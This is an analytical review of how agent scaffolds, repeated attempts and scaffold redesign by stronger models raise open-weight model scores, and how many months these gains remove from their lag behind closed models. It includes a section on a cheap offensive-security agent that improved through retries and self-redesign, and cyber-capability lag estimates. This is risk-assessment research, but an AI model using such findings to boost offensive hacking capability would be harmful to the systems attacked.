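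Opus 4.5's score in Claude Code was still rising near its limit of 8 million tokens, so a small token budget could have held back the native scaffolds, but the result barely changed when METR repeated the test with 32 million. METR did not test GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 made for Codex, which might have done better in that scaffold. METR also describes its connections to the native scaffolds as rough, and it compared each native scaffold with whichever generic one seemed to suit the model better in preliminary tests.

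People normally use Claude Code and Codex interactively, but these tasks had no human user. GPT-5 sometimes ended a run in Codex by offering to do more work if the user wanted it. A native scaffold may therefore be more useful with a person present than it was in this test.

Both models are closed and no longer current, but the result agrees with what Liu and Han later found for Claude Opus 5.5. For users of open-weight models, it suggests that lacking a native scaffold is not much of a handicap when the agent works alone.

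### Measuring gains in training compute

An extra 8 points on METR's tasks can't be compared directly with 8 points on a maths test. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) converts such gains into a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. A method's compute-equivalent gain is the multiple of training compute that would give the same improvement. If a model trained with compute C scores as high with the method as a model trained with compute C′ does without it, the gain is C′/C.

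The table shows some of their estimates, which they calculated from other researchers' results. The last column gives the computing used per answer relative to what the unaided model uses.

| Method | Evidence | Compute-equivalent gain | Computing per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A verifier picks one of 100 answers | A 6-billion-parameter model beats one with 175 billion on maths problems | over 26 | 200 times |
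| An agent searches over possible programs | GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on HumanEval | over 10 | about 80 times |
| A prompt asks for step-by-step reasoning | A 62-billion-parameter model gains more than it would from growing to 540 billion | about 9 | 10 times |
| Training to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine | A model with under 7 billion parameters beats one with 175 billion on facts and maths | over 20 | no increase |

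Most of the reviewed methods had a gain above 5, and several had gains above 20. Where a method needed extra training, that training typically used less than 1% of the original training compute.

Often no unaided model has the same score as the aided one, so the equivalent increase in training compute has to be estimated. In one example, training a model with about 200 times as much compute raised its score on maths problems from 52% to 72%, while a better verifier added 8 points. If each doubling of compute adds the same number of points, the verifier gave the same gain as training with 200^(8/20), or about 8, times as much compute.

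If the larger model had instead reached only 62%, the same 8 points would equal a 200^(8/10)-fold increase in compute, or about 69-fold. A high compute-equivalent gain can therefore result from extra training doing little for that benchmark, even when the method itself adds only a few points.

The measure does not work for agent scaffolds, because no amount of training compute would let a model without a scaffold run programs or browse the web. Davidson and colleagues suggest comparing one agent scaffold with another instead, but they had little data for this. They also expect combined methods to add less than the product of their separate gains. Multiplying the first three figures in the table would give more than 2,000, which is hardly credible.

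The 2023 estimates are probably too high for current models, because developers have since built many of these methods into training. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) estimates that training a model to reason and letting it reason for longer together improved results on maths and science tests as much as roughly ten times the training compute would. This estimate is very uncertain, and Epoch AI had too little data to produce one for Qwen or DeepSeek models. But a model that already reasons step by step can't gain much from a prompt that asks it to. Davidson and colleagues had already found smaller gains from such prompts in newer models.

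Training can also make a method more useful. Early small models struggled to learn to use tools, and AISI's results suggest that newer models gain more from very long runs than older ones did. The old figures may therefore overstate the gains from prompting and understate those from long agent runs.

### A security agent with eight hours of computing

How much a user can add matters most for security skills. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested how far a small budget could improve an agent without help from people or stronger models. The agent used the open-weight Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, and the main test was 36 exercises from a high-school competition.

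The agent solved 58% of the exercises with a single attempt at each. Eight hours of computing on one H100, a data-centre graphics card, raised this to over 81%, a relative gain of more than 40%, for less than $36. This required no training, but under the higher figure an exercise counts as solved if any of several attempts succeeds.

Most of this gain seems to come from trying again. The agent solved an average of 29.0 of the 36 exercises after ten plain attempts, compared with 29.3 after ten rounds using the best method Wei and colleagues tested.

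Further training should help even when an attacker has only one chance, because it can raise the success rate of a single attempt. Training used 7.1 of the eight GPU-hours, including the time to collect training examples and test the result. Wei and colleagues' charts show a benefit from a short period of training, but by their count of failures, the agent failed an average of 16.2 exercises before training, 16.8 after the shorter training and 16.6 after the longer one. The study is therefore good evidence that repeated attempts help, but weak evidence that such a small amount of training does.

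Extra effort also helped much less on harder exercises. Allowing 30 rounds of interaction per attempt instead of 10 raised the success rate from 48% to 58% on the high-school set. On Cybench, a set of 40 harder exercises, it rose only from 5% to 6%, and on a set of 200 from a New York University competition, it rose from about 2.5% to 3.4%. Newer open-weight models start from a much higher level, so these percentages are a poor guide to what a current model could do. But the pattern fits Ma and colleagues' result that a larger search budget did not help with the hardest coding tasks.

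Wei and colleagues also had the model redesign its own scaffold. Each round of changes and testing took about two GPU-hours, so the budget covered only about three rounds. The model found a better version, although scores varied a lot between rounds.

### A stronger model as the designer

A user can instead run the weaker model in a scaffold designed by a stronger model. The user needs the stronger model only once, at design time. If the stronger model is closed, its provider sees the design work but none of the later runs on private hardware.

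*AI4AI at Test-Time* (Qian, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with GPT-5.4-mini as the weaker model. Each designer received 195 sample questions with answers and could write any prompts or programs. The designer could test and revise its design on the samples before a final test on 3,900 questions. GPT-5.4-mini improved in all 57 runs, from 48.8% to an average of 76.3%.

| Designer of the scaffold | GPT-5.4-mini's average score |
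|---|---|
| No scaffold | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini itself | 68.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, low reasoning effort | 71.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, highest reasoning effort | 85.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% |
| Human researchers | 93.9% |

The best single run, with GPT-5.5 as designer, reached 91.2%. The larger GPT-5.4 scored 61.9% without a scaffold, so a good scaffold helped more here than a bigger model. GPT-5.4-mini also gained 19 points from scaffolds it designed for itself, which shows that much of the benefit doesn't depend on a stronger designer. More reasoning by the designer helped, but testing a design more often on the samples did not.

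These questions test whether a model can keep track of what people in a short story know and want. For example, Anna leaves her keys in a drawer, Ben moves them to a shelf while she is out, and the model has to say where Anna will look. This is very different from long agentic work, because the model has no files to edit and no need to recover from earlier mistakes.

Many of the questions also follow fixed patterns, so the designers wrote programs to answer them. A program can check a story for a statement that Anna saw Ben move the keys, then choose the answer accordingly. In the best run, code or fixed rules answered 86% of the questions. In a run with Opus 4.7 as designer, they answered practically all of them, leaving almost nothing for the weaker model to do, and the run scored 87.9%. A user with thousands of similar forms to process could benefit in the same way, but a designer can't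 write such a program for bugs that differ each time.

The starting score was also unusually low. Two of the four question sets offer only two possible answers per question, and GPT-5.4-mini scored 50.3% and 41.2% on them without a scaffold, no better than guessing. Every design included a check on the answer's format, so some of the gain may come from answers the grader previously could not read. Gemini-3.5-flash, which started at 76.1%, gained only 11 points, and its score fell in 9 of 20 combinations of designer and question set.

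### Designing scaffolds for longer tasks

*Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used tasks closer to real agent work. The agents had to find obscure facts on the web, produce office documents, or carry out everyday assistant tasks, with up to 300 steps and an hour for each run. The benchmark contains no coding tasks. The weaker model, the open-weight DeepSeek-V4-Flash, began in a bare scaffold that offered only a command line and a way to submit an answer.

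A designer could revise this scaffold up to 20 times over 48 hours. After each revision, it received the agent's results on 160 practice tasks. Huang and colleagues then tested the final version on 448 other tasks, so a designer could not fit the scaffold to the test tasks. The table compares three designs with the bare scaffold and with a set of three scaffolds people had built for these kinds of work.

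| Type of task (share of overall score) | Bare scaffold | GPT-5.6 Sol's design | Claude Opus 4.8's design | GLM-5.2's design | Built by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search (40%) | 11.7 | 44.5 | 46.5 | 45.4 | 46.7 |
| Office (40%) | 38.4 | 41.6 | 39.7 | 39.2 | 43.9 |
| General (20%) | 48.4 | 59.4 | 56.3 | 48.4 | 56.3 |
| Overall | 29.7 | 46.3 | 45.8 | 43.5 | 47.5 |

GPT-5.6 Sol's design added 16.6 points overall, and search accounts for about 13 of them. The bare scaffold had no search tool, so the designer wrote one, along with a program that removes clutter from web pages. A user could gain slightly more by installing a free search scaffold that already has such tools. On office tasks, where the bare scaffold limited the model less, none of the nine designers added more than 3.3 points.

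GPT-5.6 Sol's design beat the human one on general tasks, but by just two of the 64. Each designer had only one run, so another attempt could change the ranking.

All these gains are larger than a user should expect because of how the tasks were selected. Huang and colleagues first ran 2,329 candidate tasks in 12 different scaffolds. They discarded tasks on which the generally better scaffolds did no better, and favoured those on which scaffold quality mattered most. This is a sensible way to compare designers, but an ordinary workload would include many tasks that a better scaffold can't help with.

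A private user doesn't need a closed model to design a scaffold. The open-weight GLM-5.2 designed one that added 13.8 points to DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score for under $40, while using GPT-5.6 Sol cost more than $500. Qwen3.6-27B, which fits on one large graphics card, added 9.7 points. GLM-5.2 also designed a scaffold for itself, which raised its score from 38.0 to 48.4.

These costs exclude the practice runs. Some tasks require three attempts each time, so a full set of 20 revisions can involve 4,480 runs by the weaker model. That could take weeks on a single machine, so the effort makes sense only for someone who will use the scaffold many times or can reuse it with other models.

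### Redesigning the scaffold or trying again

The same compute could instead go towards repeated attempts. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared these two uses of compute on Terminal-Bench 2.1, giving each method five attempts per task. The figures are averages over Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini, and the models did not see the benchmark's tests.

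| Method | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Original scaffold, one attempt | 68.2% |
| One scaffold, redesigned for all tasks | 67.4% |
| Scaffold redesigned separately for each task | 71.8% |
| Each attempt revises the previous one | 69.3% |
| Five separate attempts, with the model picking one | 72.3% |

Redesigning one scaffold for all tasks did not help. A user could normally spread the effort of a redesign over many later tasks, but that is no advantage if the new scaffold is no better than the old one. Even when the designer saw the test results, the redesigned scaffold solved only 69.7% of tasks with one attempt per task, compared with 67.6% for the original.

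The conflict with *Evo-Bench* is smaller than it looks. Wang and colleagues started from a scaffold that already worked well on command-line tasks, while Huang and colleagues started from one that lacked a basic tool. Wang and colleagues also allowed only five rounds of changes and tested only closed models, so weaker models or a longer search might show larger gains.

On ARC-AGI-3, a set of long games whose rules the agent has to discover as it plays, redesigning the scaffold for each game raised the score 80% above that of repeated revision with a fixed scaffold. These games give frequent feedback, which most office or coding work does not.

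Whether the designer needs to be strong also seems to depend on what it builds. In *AI4AI* and *Evo-Bench*, stronger designers generally did better. But *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found little difference among seven designers, from the small open-weight Qwen3.5-9B to Claude Opus 4.6. Their average gains differed by at most 3.1 points on each of three agent benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified.

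Lin and colleagues let the designers change written material, such as instructions and notes from earlier tasks, but not the tools. In one case, an agent repeatedly failed to filter some records by type. Qwen3.5-9B and Opus 4.6 both wrote instructions that included the missing step, and the agent solved the task with either version. Writing down a missing step after seeing a failure takes much less skill than programming a search tool. A private user could therefore let a small local model update the notes, and look for a stronger designer only when the scaffold lacks a tool that no free alternative provides.

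## Whether scaffold gains carry over between models, and which models gain most

Most users install a scaffold that someone else tuned on a different model, so they need to know whether it will help theirs too. A scaffold whose gains carry over to other models doesn't necessarily help weaker ones catch up. If it raises one model's score from 30% to 40% and another's from 60% to 80%, both improve, but the gap between them grows from 30 points to 40.

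### Using a scaffold tuned on another model

In *MemoHarness*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a program improve a bare scaffold over ten rounds, using the closed model GPT-5.3-Codex on Terminal-Bench tasks. After each round, the program recorded which part of the scaffold seemed responsible for each failure. The finished scaffold looks up similar past tasks before starting a new one. The researchers then gave this scaffold to six other models without further tuning.

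| Model | Base setting | Tuned scaffold | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex (used for tuning) | 72.2% | 80.6% | 8.4 |
| GLM-5 (open) | 50.0% | 73.3% | 23.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (open) | 33.3% | 44.4% | 11.1 |
| Qwen3.5-397B (open) | 44.4% | 52.8% | 8.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.1% | 69.4% | 8.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.0% | 58.3% | 5.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 50.0% | 53.8% | 3.8 |

The six models gained 10 points on average, slightly more than the model used for tuning. The test had only 18 tasks, so the average gain is less than two tasks per model. All six scores rose, which would happen about once in 64 tries if the scaffold made no difference and each score were equally likely to rise or fall. The scaffold therefore probably helps on these 18 tasks, but another 18 could give a very different average.

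The test and tuning tasks also came from the same benchmark. On SWE-Bench Pro, the tuned scaffold raised GPT-5.3-Codex from 70.6% to 76.5%. Those scores match 12 and 13 tasks out of 17, so the whole gain may be one more solved task.

Single parts of a scaffold can carry over between models too. In *Beyond the Model*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added parts to mini-swe-agent one at a time and tested them on ProgramBench, where agents can run a working program and must write a whole program from scratch that behaves the same way. The table gives the change in score for two models.

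| Part added | Qwen3.7-Max | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Helper agents designed for this kind of task | +5.9 | +4.5 |
| Separate tools for files | +4.6 | +3.5 |
| Shortening of old context | −4.9 | −3.9 |
| All parts together | +7.4 | +6.2 |

Planning also helped both models a little, and general-purpose helper agents lowered both scores. But the two models started within about two points of each other, so much weaker models may not respond the same way. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) describes an experiment with four open-weight models in which planning was "an accuracy scaffold for weaker models" but only "a cost saver for stronger models".

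A scaffold component seems to carry over to a new model when that model has the same weakness under the same conditions. Shortening old context helped all four models that Lewis tested with a very small context window. It hurt both models tested on ProgramBench, where they had a much larger window and needed details from early in the run.

### Models trained for one scaffold

Many small open-weight coding models have been fine-tuned on records of agents at work, and they learn the patterns of the scaffold that produced those records. *DCAS* (Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan, 2026) tested four of these models, and the two models they were fine-tuned from, in four scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified.

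| Model | OpenHands | mini-swe-agent | OpenCode | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 29.0% | 8.0% | 18.4% | 23.2% |
| SWE-Lego-Qwen3-32B | 52.6% | 37.6% | 8.4% | 44.2% |
| SERA-32B | 54.2% | 26.4% | 35.8% | 33.4% |
| Qwen3-32B-Nex-N1 | 50.5% | 15.6% | 26.2% | 50.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, untrained | 25.2% | 14.0% | 27.6% | 26.8% |
| Nebius-SWE-Rebench-30B | 49.7% | 20.4% | 35.8% | 46.0% |

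SWE-Lego scored 52.6% in OpenHands, where its training records came from, but 8.4% in OpenCode. It had learned to write tool calls in a format that OpenCode couldn't read, so in most runs OpenCode found no action to carry out. The model did much better in mini-swe-agent, which has no tool-call format.

The other three trained models did worst in mini-swe-agent, so format can't be the whole explanation. Thangarajah and colleagues point to planning habits, such as how a model divides its work and when it switches from exploring to editing. Claude Code and OpenCode have a separate planning phase, OpenHands spreads planning over the run, and mini-swe-agent leaves planning to the model.

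The direct evidence for this explanation is weak. When Thangarajah and colleagues asked two of the models to write a plan first, the models' scores in Claude Code and OpenCode rose by 1.8 to 2.4 points, much less than the 14 points Nebius's model had lost in OpenCode. Plans written by stronger models helped more, but a good plan could help even if poor planning had not caused the loss.

In scaffolds that fit them poorly, these models usually lost only part of their gains from training. In 15 of the 16 combinations in the table, the trained model still beat its untrained version. The exception was SWE-Lego in OpenCode.

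*CoTrace* (2026) found that even variants of a single scaffold can differ too much for runs from one to help train a model for another. It alternated between revising a scaffold and retraining the open-weight Qwen3.5-9B, testing each change on 102 command-line tasks. Retraining on 30 to 50 successful runs per round, all recorded in the current scaffold, added six solved tasks in total. Retraining on 149 to 308 runs from rival versions of the scaffold never produced a model that beat the old one. The trained models also did worse in a mismatched scaffold.

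A user who downloads a specialised model should therefore try it first in the scaffold that produced its training records. General models may be less sensitive to the choice of scaffold, like the DeepSeek model trained on many tool formats. But varied training doesn't guarantee this, since Nex-N1 also learned from many formats and still fell to 15.6% in mini-swe-agent.

### How rankings change between pairings

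If a scaffold suits some models better than others, the result of comparing models can depend on the scaffold they share. *Pairing Matters* (Zhao, Poskitt and Lo, 2026) tested three open-weight models that each run on a single data-centre graphics card. The table shows how many of 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks each model solved.

| Scaffold | GLM-4.7-Flash | Qwen3-Coder-Next | Devstral Small |
|---|---|---|---|
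| OpenCode | 51 | 61 | 44 |
| OpenHands | 42 | 63 | 54 |
| mini-swe-agent | 49 | 57 | 22 |
| SWE-agent | 51 | 22 | 31 |
| AutoCodeRover | 28 | 19 | 27 |
| Agentless | 23 | 39 | 17 |

Qwen solved 21 more tasks than GLM in OpenHands but 29 fewer in SWE-agent. Both differences are too large to be chance. Devstral did best in OpenHands, whose maintainers helped develop the model. The last two scaffolds ran without some of their usual testing steps, so their low scores may not reflect what they can do.

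A rank correlation measures how closely the order of scaffolds for one model matches the order for another, from 1 (identical) through 0 (unrelated) to −1 (reversed). In the table, it is about 0.23 for Qwen and GLM, 0.54 for Qwen and Devstral, and 0.52 for GLM and Devstral. These figures are rough, because with only six scaffolds even a correlation of 0.8 would not be statistically significant.

ClawBeat's *Fryday #8* (2026), an AI-generated summary of a blog post, reports a more extreme rank correlation of −0.05 between the scores of GLM-5.2 and Gemma 4 26B-A4B across ten scaffolds on SWE-bench Pro. GLM's score ranged from 23.2% to 52.4% and Gemma's from 15.2% to 36.0%. The summary names no study and gives no scores for individual scaffolds, so readers can't use it to check the calculation. With only ten scaffolds, a measured correlation of −0.05 would be compatible with a true correlation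 anywhere from about −0.7 to 0.6.

Scaffold rankings can agree closely across models when every scaffold works properly with every model. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, where one adapter handled all the patches, the seven scaffolds ranked in the same order with GLM 5.1 as with Qwen 3.6-flash. The correlation between GLM 5.1 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash was 0.86. It was about −0.5 between Nemotron and gpt-oss in Zarzycki's experiment, where many runs produced no usable action. Low correlations may therefore mostly reflect poor fit between scaffolds and models.

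Even an established scaffold can make the gap between two models look much larger if it works poorly with one of them. On Liu and Han's larger task set, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash leads Qwen3.8-27B by about 2.5 points in mini-swe-agent, 5 in Claude Code and 13.5 in OpenCode, which does not continue Qwen's replies when they are cut off.

Models with similar scores are the most likely to change rank when the scaffold changes. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026), which ranks five models by how well they improve scaffolds, found that mainly the middle-ranked models changed places between OpenCode and mini-swe-agent.

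A scaffold's relative cost also varies with the model. Runta, which sells computing environments for agents, tested 22 scaffold configurations with five models on 62 command-line tasks, for a total of 27,280 runs (*Introducing FrontierHarness Eval v1.1*). Each model had a different best-value scaffold. Codex was the cheapest per task with GLM-5.3 but ranked 16th with Kimi K3.

Most of those best-value winners are uncertain. When Runta repeatedly resampled the tasks, Codex stayed first with GLM-5.3 in 99.6% of the samples, but the winners for the other four models stayed first in only 25% to 53%. The typical scaffold moved 11 places in the cost ranking between models, compared with about 15 if the rankings were random, so costs carry over to some extent.

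### Whether weaker models depend more on a native scaffold

Ramp, a business software company, ran coding agents in their native scaffolds and in a generic one that offers only a command line. In *Smart models probably don't need their own harness*, the blogger micjm (2026) compared each model's change in score with its rating on an index of overall ability. The table shows the three models that lost most in the generic scaffold and the three that lost least.

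| Model | Ability index | Native scaffold | Generic scaffold | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 21 | 52.4% | 42.6% | −9.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 42 | 70.4% | 60.6% | −9.8 |
| Grok 4.7 | 35 | 64.4% | 55.4% | −9.0 |
| Muse Wonder | 41 | 58.6% | 57.8% | −0.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 62 | 73.4% | 73.0% | −0.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52 | 67.8% | 71.2% | +3.4 |

Across 13 models, stronger ones tended to lose less. Differences in ability accounted for 30% of the variation in the change, and a trend this strong would arise by chance about 5% of the time. One exception is Muse Wonder, which lost 9 points less than GPT-6.1 Terra despite having nearly the same rating.

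The developer may matter as much as the model's strength. The two strongest models in the table are from Anthropic, and two of the three largest losses are for OpenAI models. Claude models may be good at working from a command line, or Codex may help OpenAI's models more than Claude Code helps Anthropic's. micjm left out results from OpenCode, so the pattern may not hold for open-weight models that have no native scaffold.

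Older evidence points to the opposite conclusion. *The Harness Moves the Score* (Donahue, 2026) compared Claude Code with CORE-Agent, a Princeton scaffold, on the 45 tasks of CORE-Bench Hard.

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 28.9% | 46.7% | 17.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.8% | 62.2% | 24.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42.2% | 77.8% | 35.6 |

The strongest model gained twice as much as the weakest, a difference of eight tasks, but this result comes from one benchmark and one developer. Opus 4.5 did equally well in the two scaffolds compared in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, so its large gain here may partly reflect a poor fit with CORE-Agent.

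Donahue also compared 44 pairs of leaderboard entries that use the same model in different scaffolds. The gap between scaffolds grew by 0.24 points for each extra point on the ability index, or about 8 points from the weakest model to the strongest. These pairs mix many benchmarks and types of scaffold, so they are only weak evidence that stronger models gain more, but they count against the idea that scaffolds always have less effect as models improve.

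The Ramp data and the CORE-Bench results cover different models and tasks. Opus 5.5 is newer than the three models in the CORE-Bench comparison and may need less of the help that Claude Code provides. CORE-Bench tasks require an agent to reproduce the results of a scientific paper, which can involve more setup than an ordinary bug fix.

Some open-weight models now have native scaffolds too, and their benefit looks small. Kimi K3 scored 88.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 in Moonshot's Kimi Code and 85.0% in a scaffold from the testing company Artificial Analysis, a difference of about three tasks, according to the newsletter writer msukhareva. Liu and Han mention that Zhipu advertises a 2.4-point lead over Claude Code for its own scaffold. Liu and Han also ran DeepSeek-V4-Flash in DeepSeek's scaffold, where it solved 21 of the 45 hard tasks, compared with 19 to 23 in the other three scaffolds.

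### Points and log-odds can give opposite answers

Which model gains more also depends on the scale used to measure the gain. One alternative to percentage points is log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which Gundlach and colleagues used and which gives more weight to gains near 0% and 100%. In the invented example below, both models move to the same better scaffold.

| Model | Before | After | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds | Share of failures removed |
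|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 40% | 55% | 15 | 0.61 | 25% |
| Stronger | 85% | 94% | 9 | 1.02 | 60% |

The weaker model gains more in points, which narrows the gap between the models from 45 points to 39, but the stronger model gains more in log-odds, which widens the gap from 2.14 to 2.55.

Even if a scaffold helps every model equally in log-odds, the gains in percentage points differ. A log-odds gain of 0.5 raises a score of 10% to 15%, 50% to 62% and 90% to 94%. In a study that reports percentage points, mid-level models will therefore appear to benefit most.

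The choice between percentage points and log-odds also changes comparisons in real results. GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra both lost 9.8 points in Ramp's generic scaffold, but Terra, the stronger model, lost slightly more in log-odds (0.44 compared with 0.39). In Thangarajah and colleagues' table, the scores of the untrained Qwen3-32B span 21 points and those of SERA-32B span 28, which supports their conclusion that training made models more dependent on the scaffold. In log-odds, however, the untrained model has the wider span (1.55 compared with 1.19). The conclusion still holds on both scales for the other three trained models.

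The choice between points and log-odds matters even more near the top of a benchmark. Inkling's scores on SWE-Bench Pro V2 varied by 7.5 points between scaffolds and Kimi K3's by 1.7, but in log-odds the two ranges are much closer (0.72 and 0.57).

Percentage points are more useful for someone with a fixed set of similar tasks, because they show how many more tasks the agent will complete. Log-odds are better for judging whether a scaffold helps weak models more than strong ones, because they partly correct for the limited room for improvement near 100%. But they exaggerate small changes there. If the last few tasks on a benchmark are faulty, an agent that passes one of them by luck appears to have improved a lot. A claim about which models gain more is therefore safest when both scales agree, as they do for the three Claude models on CORE-Bench.

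### The kind of task matters

Hu and colleagues compared mini-swe-agent with the more elaborate OpenCode, using five Qwen and five DeepSeek models of increasing strength. On 300 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, OpenCode's lead shrank from 6.0 points with the weakest Qwen model to 2.7 with the strongest.

The DeepSeek results were less regular. OpenCode hardly helped DeepSeek-R1, the weakest model, and the middle models gained the most points. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the strongest, OpenCode scored 34.3%, compared with 33.7% for mini-swe-agent. A ceiling does not explain this small gain, because V4-Pro had plenty of room to improve. Hu and colleagues suggest that a model can be too weak to use a complex scaffold or strong enough not to need it.

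Older leaderboard entries for Claude show a clearer decline. OpenHands's lead over mini-swe-agent fell from 13.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 5.5 points with Claude Sonnet 4, or from 0.57 to 0.25 in log-odds.

The pattern reversed on less familiar work. Hu and colleagues also used 70 ProgramBench tasks and the 54 tasks of GitTaskBench, where agents must work out how to use an existing project for a practical purpose. On ProgramBench, only the newest models did consistently better in OpenCode. On GitTaskBench, OpenCode began to help at the fourth-weakest Qwen model and the third-weakest DeepSeek model.

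Across all 200 ProgramBench tasks, OpenCode added 8.8 points to Qwen3.7-Max's score and 7.3 to DeepSeek-V4-Pro's, far more than it added to either model's score on SWE-Bench Pro. Fixing a bug usually means changing a few files in a familiar sequence of steps, and newer models have probably been trained heavily on it. Building a whole program leaves more for a scaffold to organise, but the model has to be good enough to use that help.

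These comparisons used too few tasks. The difference between two models' gains varies by chance about 1.4 times as much as one model's gain does. With 300 tasks and the variation between runs that Liu and Han found, researchers could reliably detect a difference of 8 or 9 points, but the Qwen models' gains on SWE-Bench Pro differ by 3.3 points. The steady decline across five models makes a real trend more likely, though each step could easily be due to chance.

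### When a shared scaffold narrows the gap

A shared scaffold narrows the gap between models when it supplies something only the weaker one lacks. The scores from Zheng and colleagues show this for Qwen 3.6-flash and the stronger GLM 5.1. GLM leads by 24.4 points in GenericAgent, the worst scaffold for both models, but by only 10.3 points in Hermes Agent, the best for both. The gap also falls from 1.00 to 0.48 in log-odds, so a ceiling effect doesn't fully explain the narrowing. Similarly, in *AI4AI*, the model that started lower gained far more.

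Switching scaffolds leaves the gap between two models about the same when both can already use either scaffold well. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash leads GLM 5.1 by 8.6 points in both GenericAgent and Hermes Agent, although each model gains about 10 points from the switch.

The gap between stronger and weaker models widens when a scaffold offers help that only the stronger model can use. Opus 4.5 leads Sonnet 4 on CORE-Bench by 13 points in CORE-Agent and by 31 in Claude Code. ProgramBench shows the same tendency, and larger token budgets have also helped stronger models more. The gap also widens when a scaffold happens to fit only the stronger model, as with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B in OpenCode.

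Most of the apparent narrowing of the gap between open-weight and closed models in *MemoHarness* comes from GLM-5. The three open-weight models gained 14 points on average, and the three closed models other than GPT-5.3-Codex gained 6. Without GLM-5, the open-weight models' average gain is only 4 points larger, which is less than one of the 18 tasks is worth. GLM-5's low starting score does not explain its large gain, because GPT-4.1 also started at 50.0% and gained only 3.8 points.

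A better shared scaffold will probably do little to help leading open-weight models catch up with stronger models on ordinary bug fixing, because both already work well in simple scaffolds. A small local model has more to gain, especially if its current scaffold often parses its actions incorrectly or overfills its context window. On long, unfamiliar tasks, however, the same improvements could leave the small model further behind.

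## How many months of lag the gains remove

A better scaffold or a larger inference budget raises an open-weight model's score. How many months of lag that gain removes depends on how quickly closed models advance and whether they get the same improvements.

### Measured lags

Estimates of the lag for 2026 range from about two months to eight. Epoch AI, Mozilla and Raschka calculated it from benchmark scores. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a separate Epoch AI index that covers only security skills. Two government bodies ran their own tests. AISI reported its results in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in a May evaluation (CAISI, 2026) and GLM-5.2 in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

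| Source | Date | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | General index | 4 months |
| CAISI | May 2026 | General ability of DeepSeek V4 Pro | about 8 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | General ability of GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Security skills of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla | September 2026 | Time horizons, from METR's data | 4.4 months |
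| Barry | October 2026 | Security index | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | General index from Artificial Analysis | 93 days |

For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and looked for the latest date on which the best model in the world was not significantly better. That date was four months earlier on average, and the best open-weight model trailed by an average of 8 index points. An earlier calculation, covering January 2023 to October 2025, gave a lag of three months.

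This rule is lenient because it counts an open-weight model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5% of Epoch AI's recalculations of the index on resampled benchmark scores. When Epoch AI instead required the open-weight model to have a higher score, the lag rose to six months. Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out in April 2026, above GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) but below Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). The strict rule puts it five months behind at release, while the lenient rule could count it as level with Gemini 3 Pro.

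Raschka compared exact scores. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, the model was 64 days behind Claude Fable 5.1, the first closed model to score as high. It still led the open-weight models on 3 December, so by then the lag had grown to 93 days. The lag keeps growing until a better open-weight model appears, so the lag on release day is shorter than the average over time. Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

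The estimated lag also depends on the test. Zhipu placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, which would mean a lag of two months at most. CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, an unpublished test in which agents rewrite a program in another language. GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% on PortBench and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%, a wider gap than on the public SWE-bench Verified (75.3% and 87.1%). Developers cannot tune a model to a test they have never seen, and Epoch AI gives the same reason for thinking its own four-month estimate may be too low.

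The security index combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can build a working exploit, according to Epoch AI. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3 scored 160, between GPT-5.4 (157, March) and GPT-5.5 (162, April). The leading closed models had reached 171. Some of these scores come from only a few tests, so a difference of 2 or 3 points is not reliable.

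### Level on short tasks, behind on long ones

AISI gave open-weight and closed models the same security tasks and the same token limits. The first part had 70 short tasks, some easy enough for a technically minded beginner and others requiring an expert. Each model had five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens for each, and AISI averaged the success rates.

At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was released five months earlier. Open-weight models from January to September 2025 trailed by 6 to 10 months in AISI's internal tests, so the gap narrowed.

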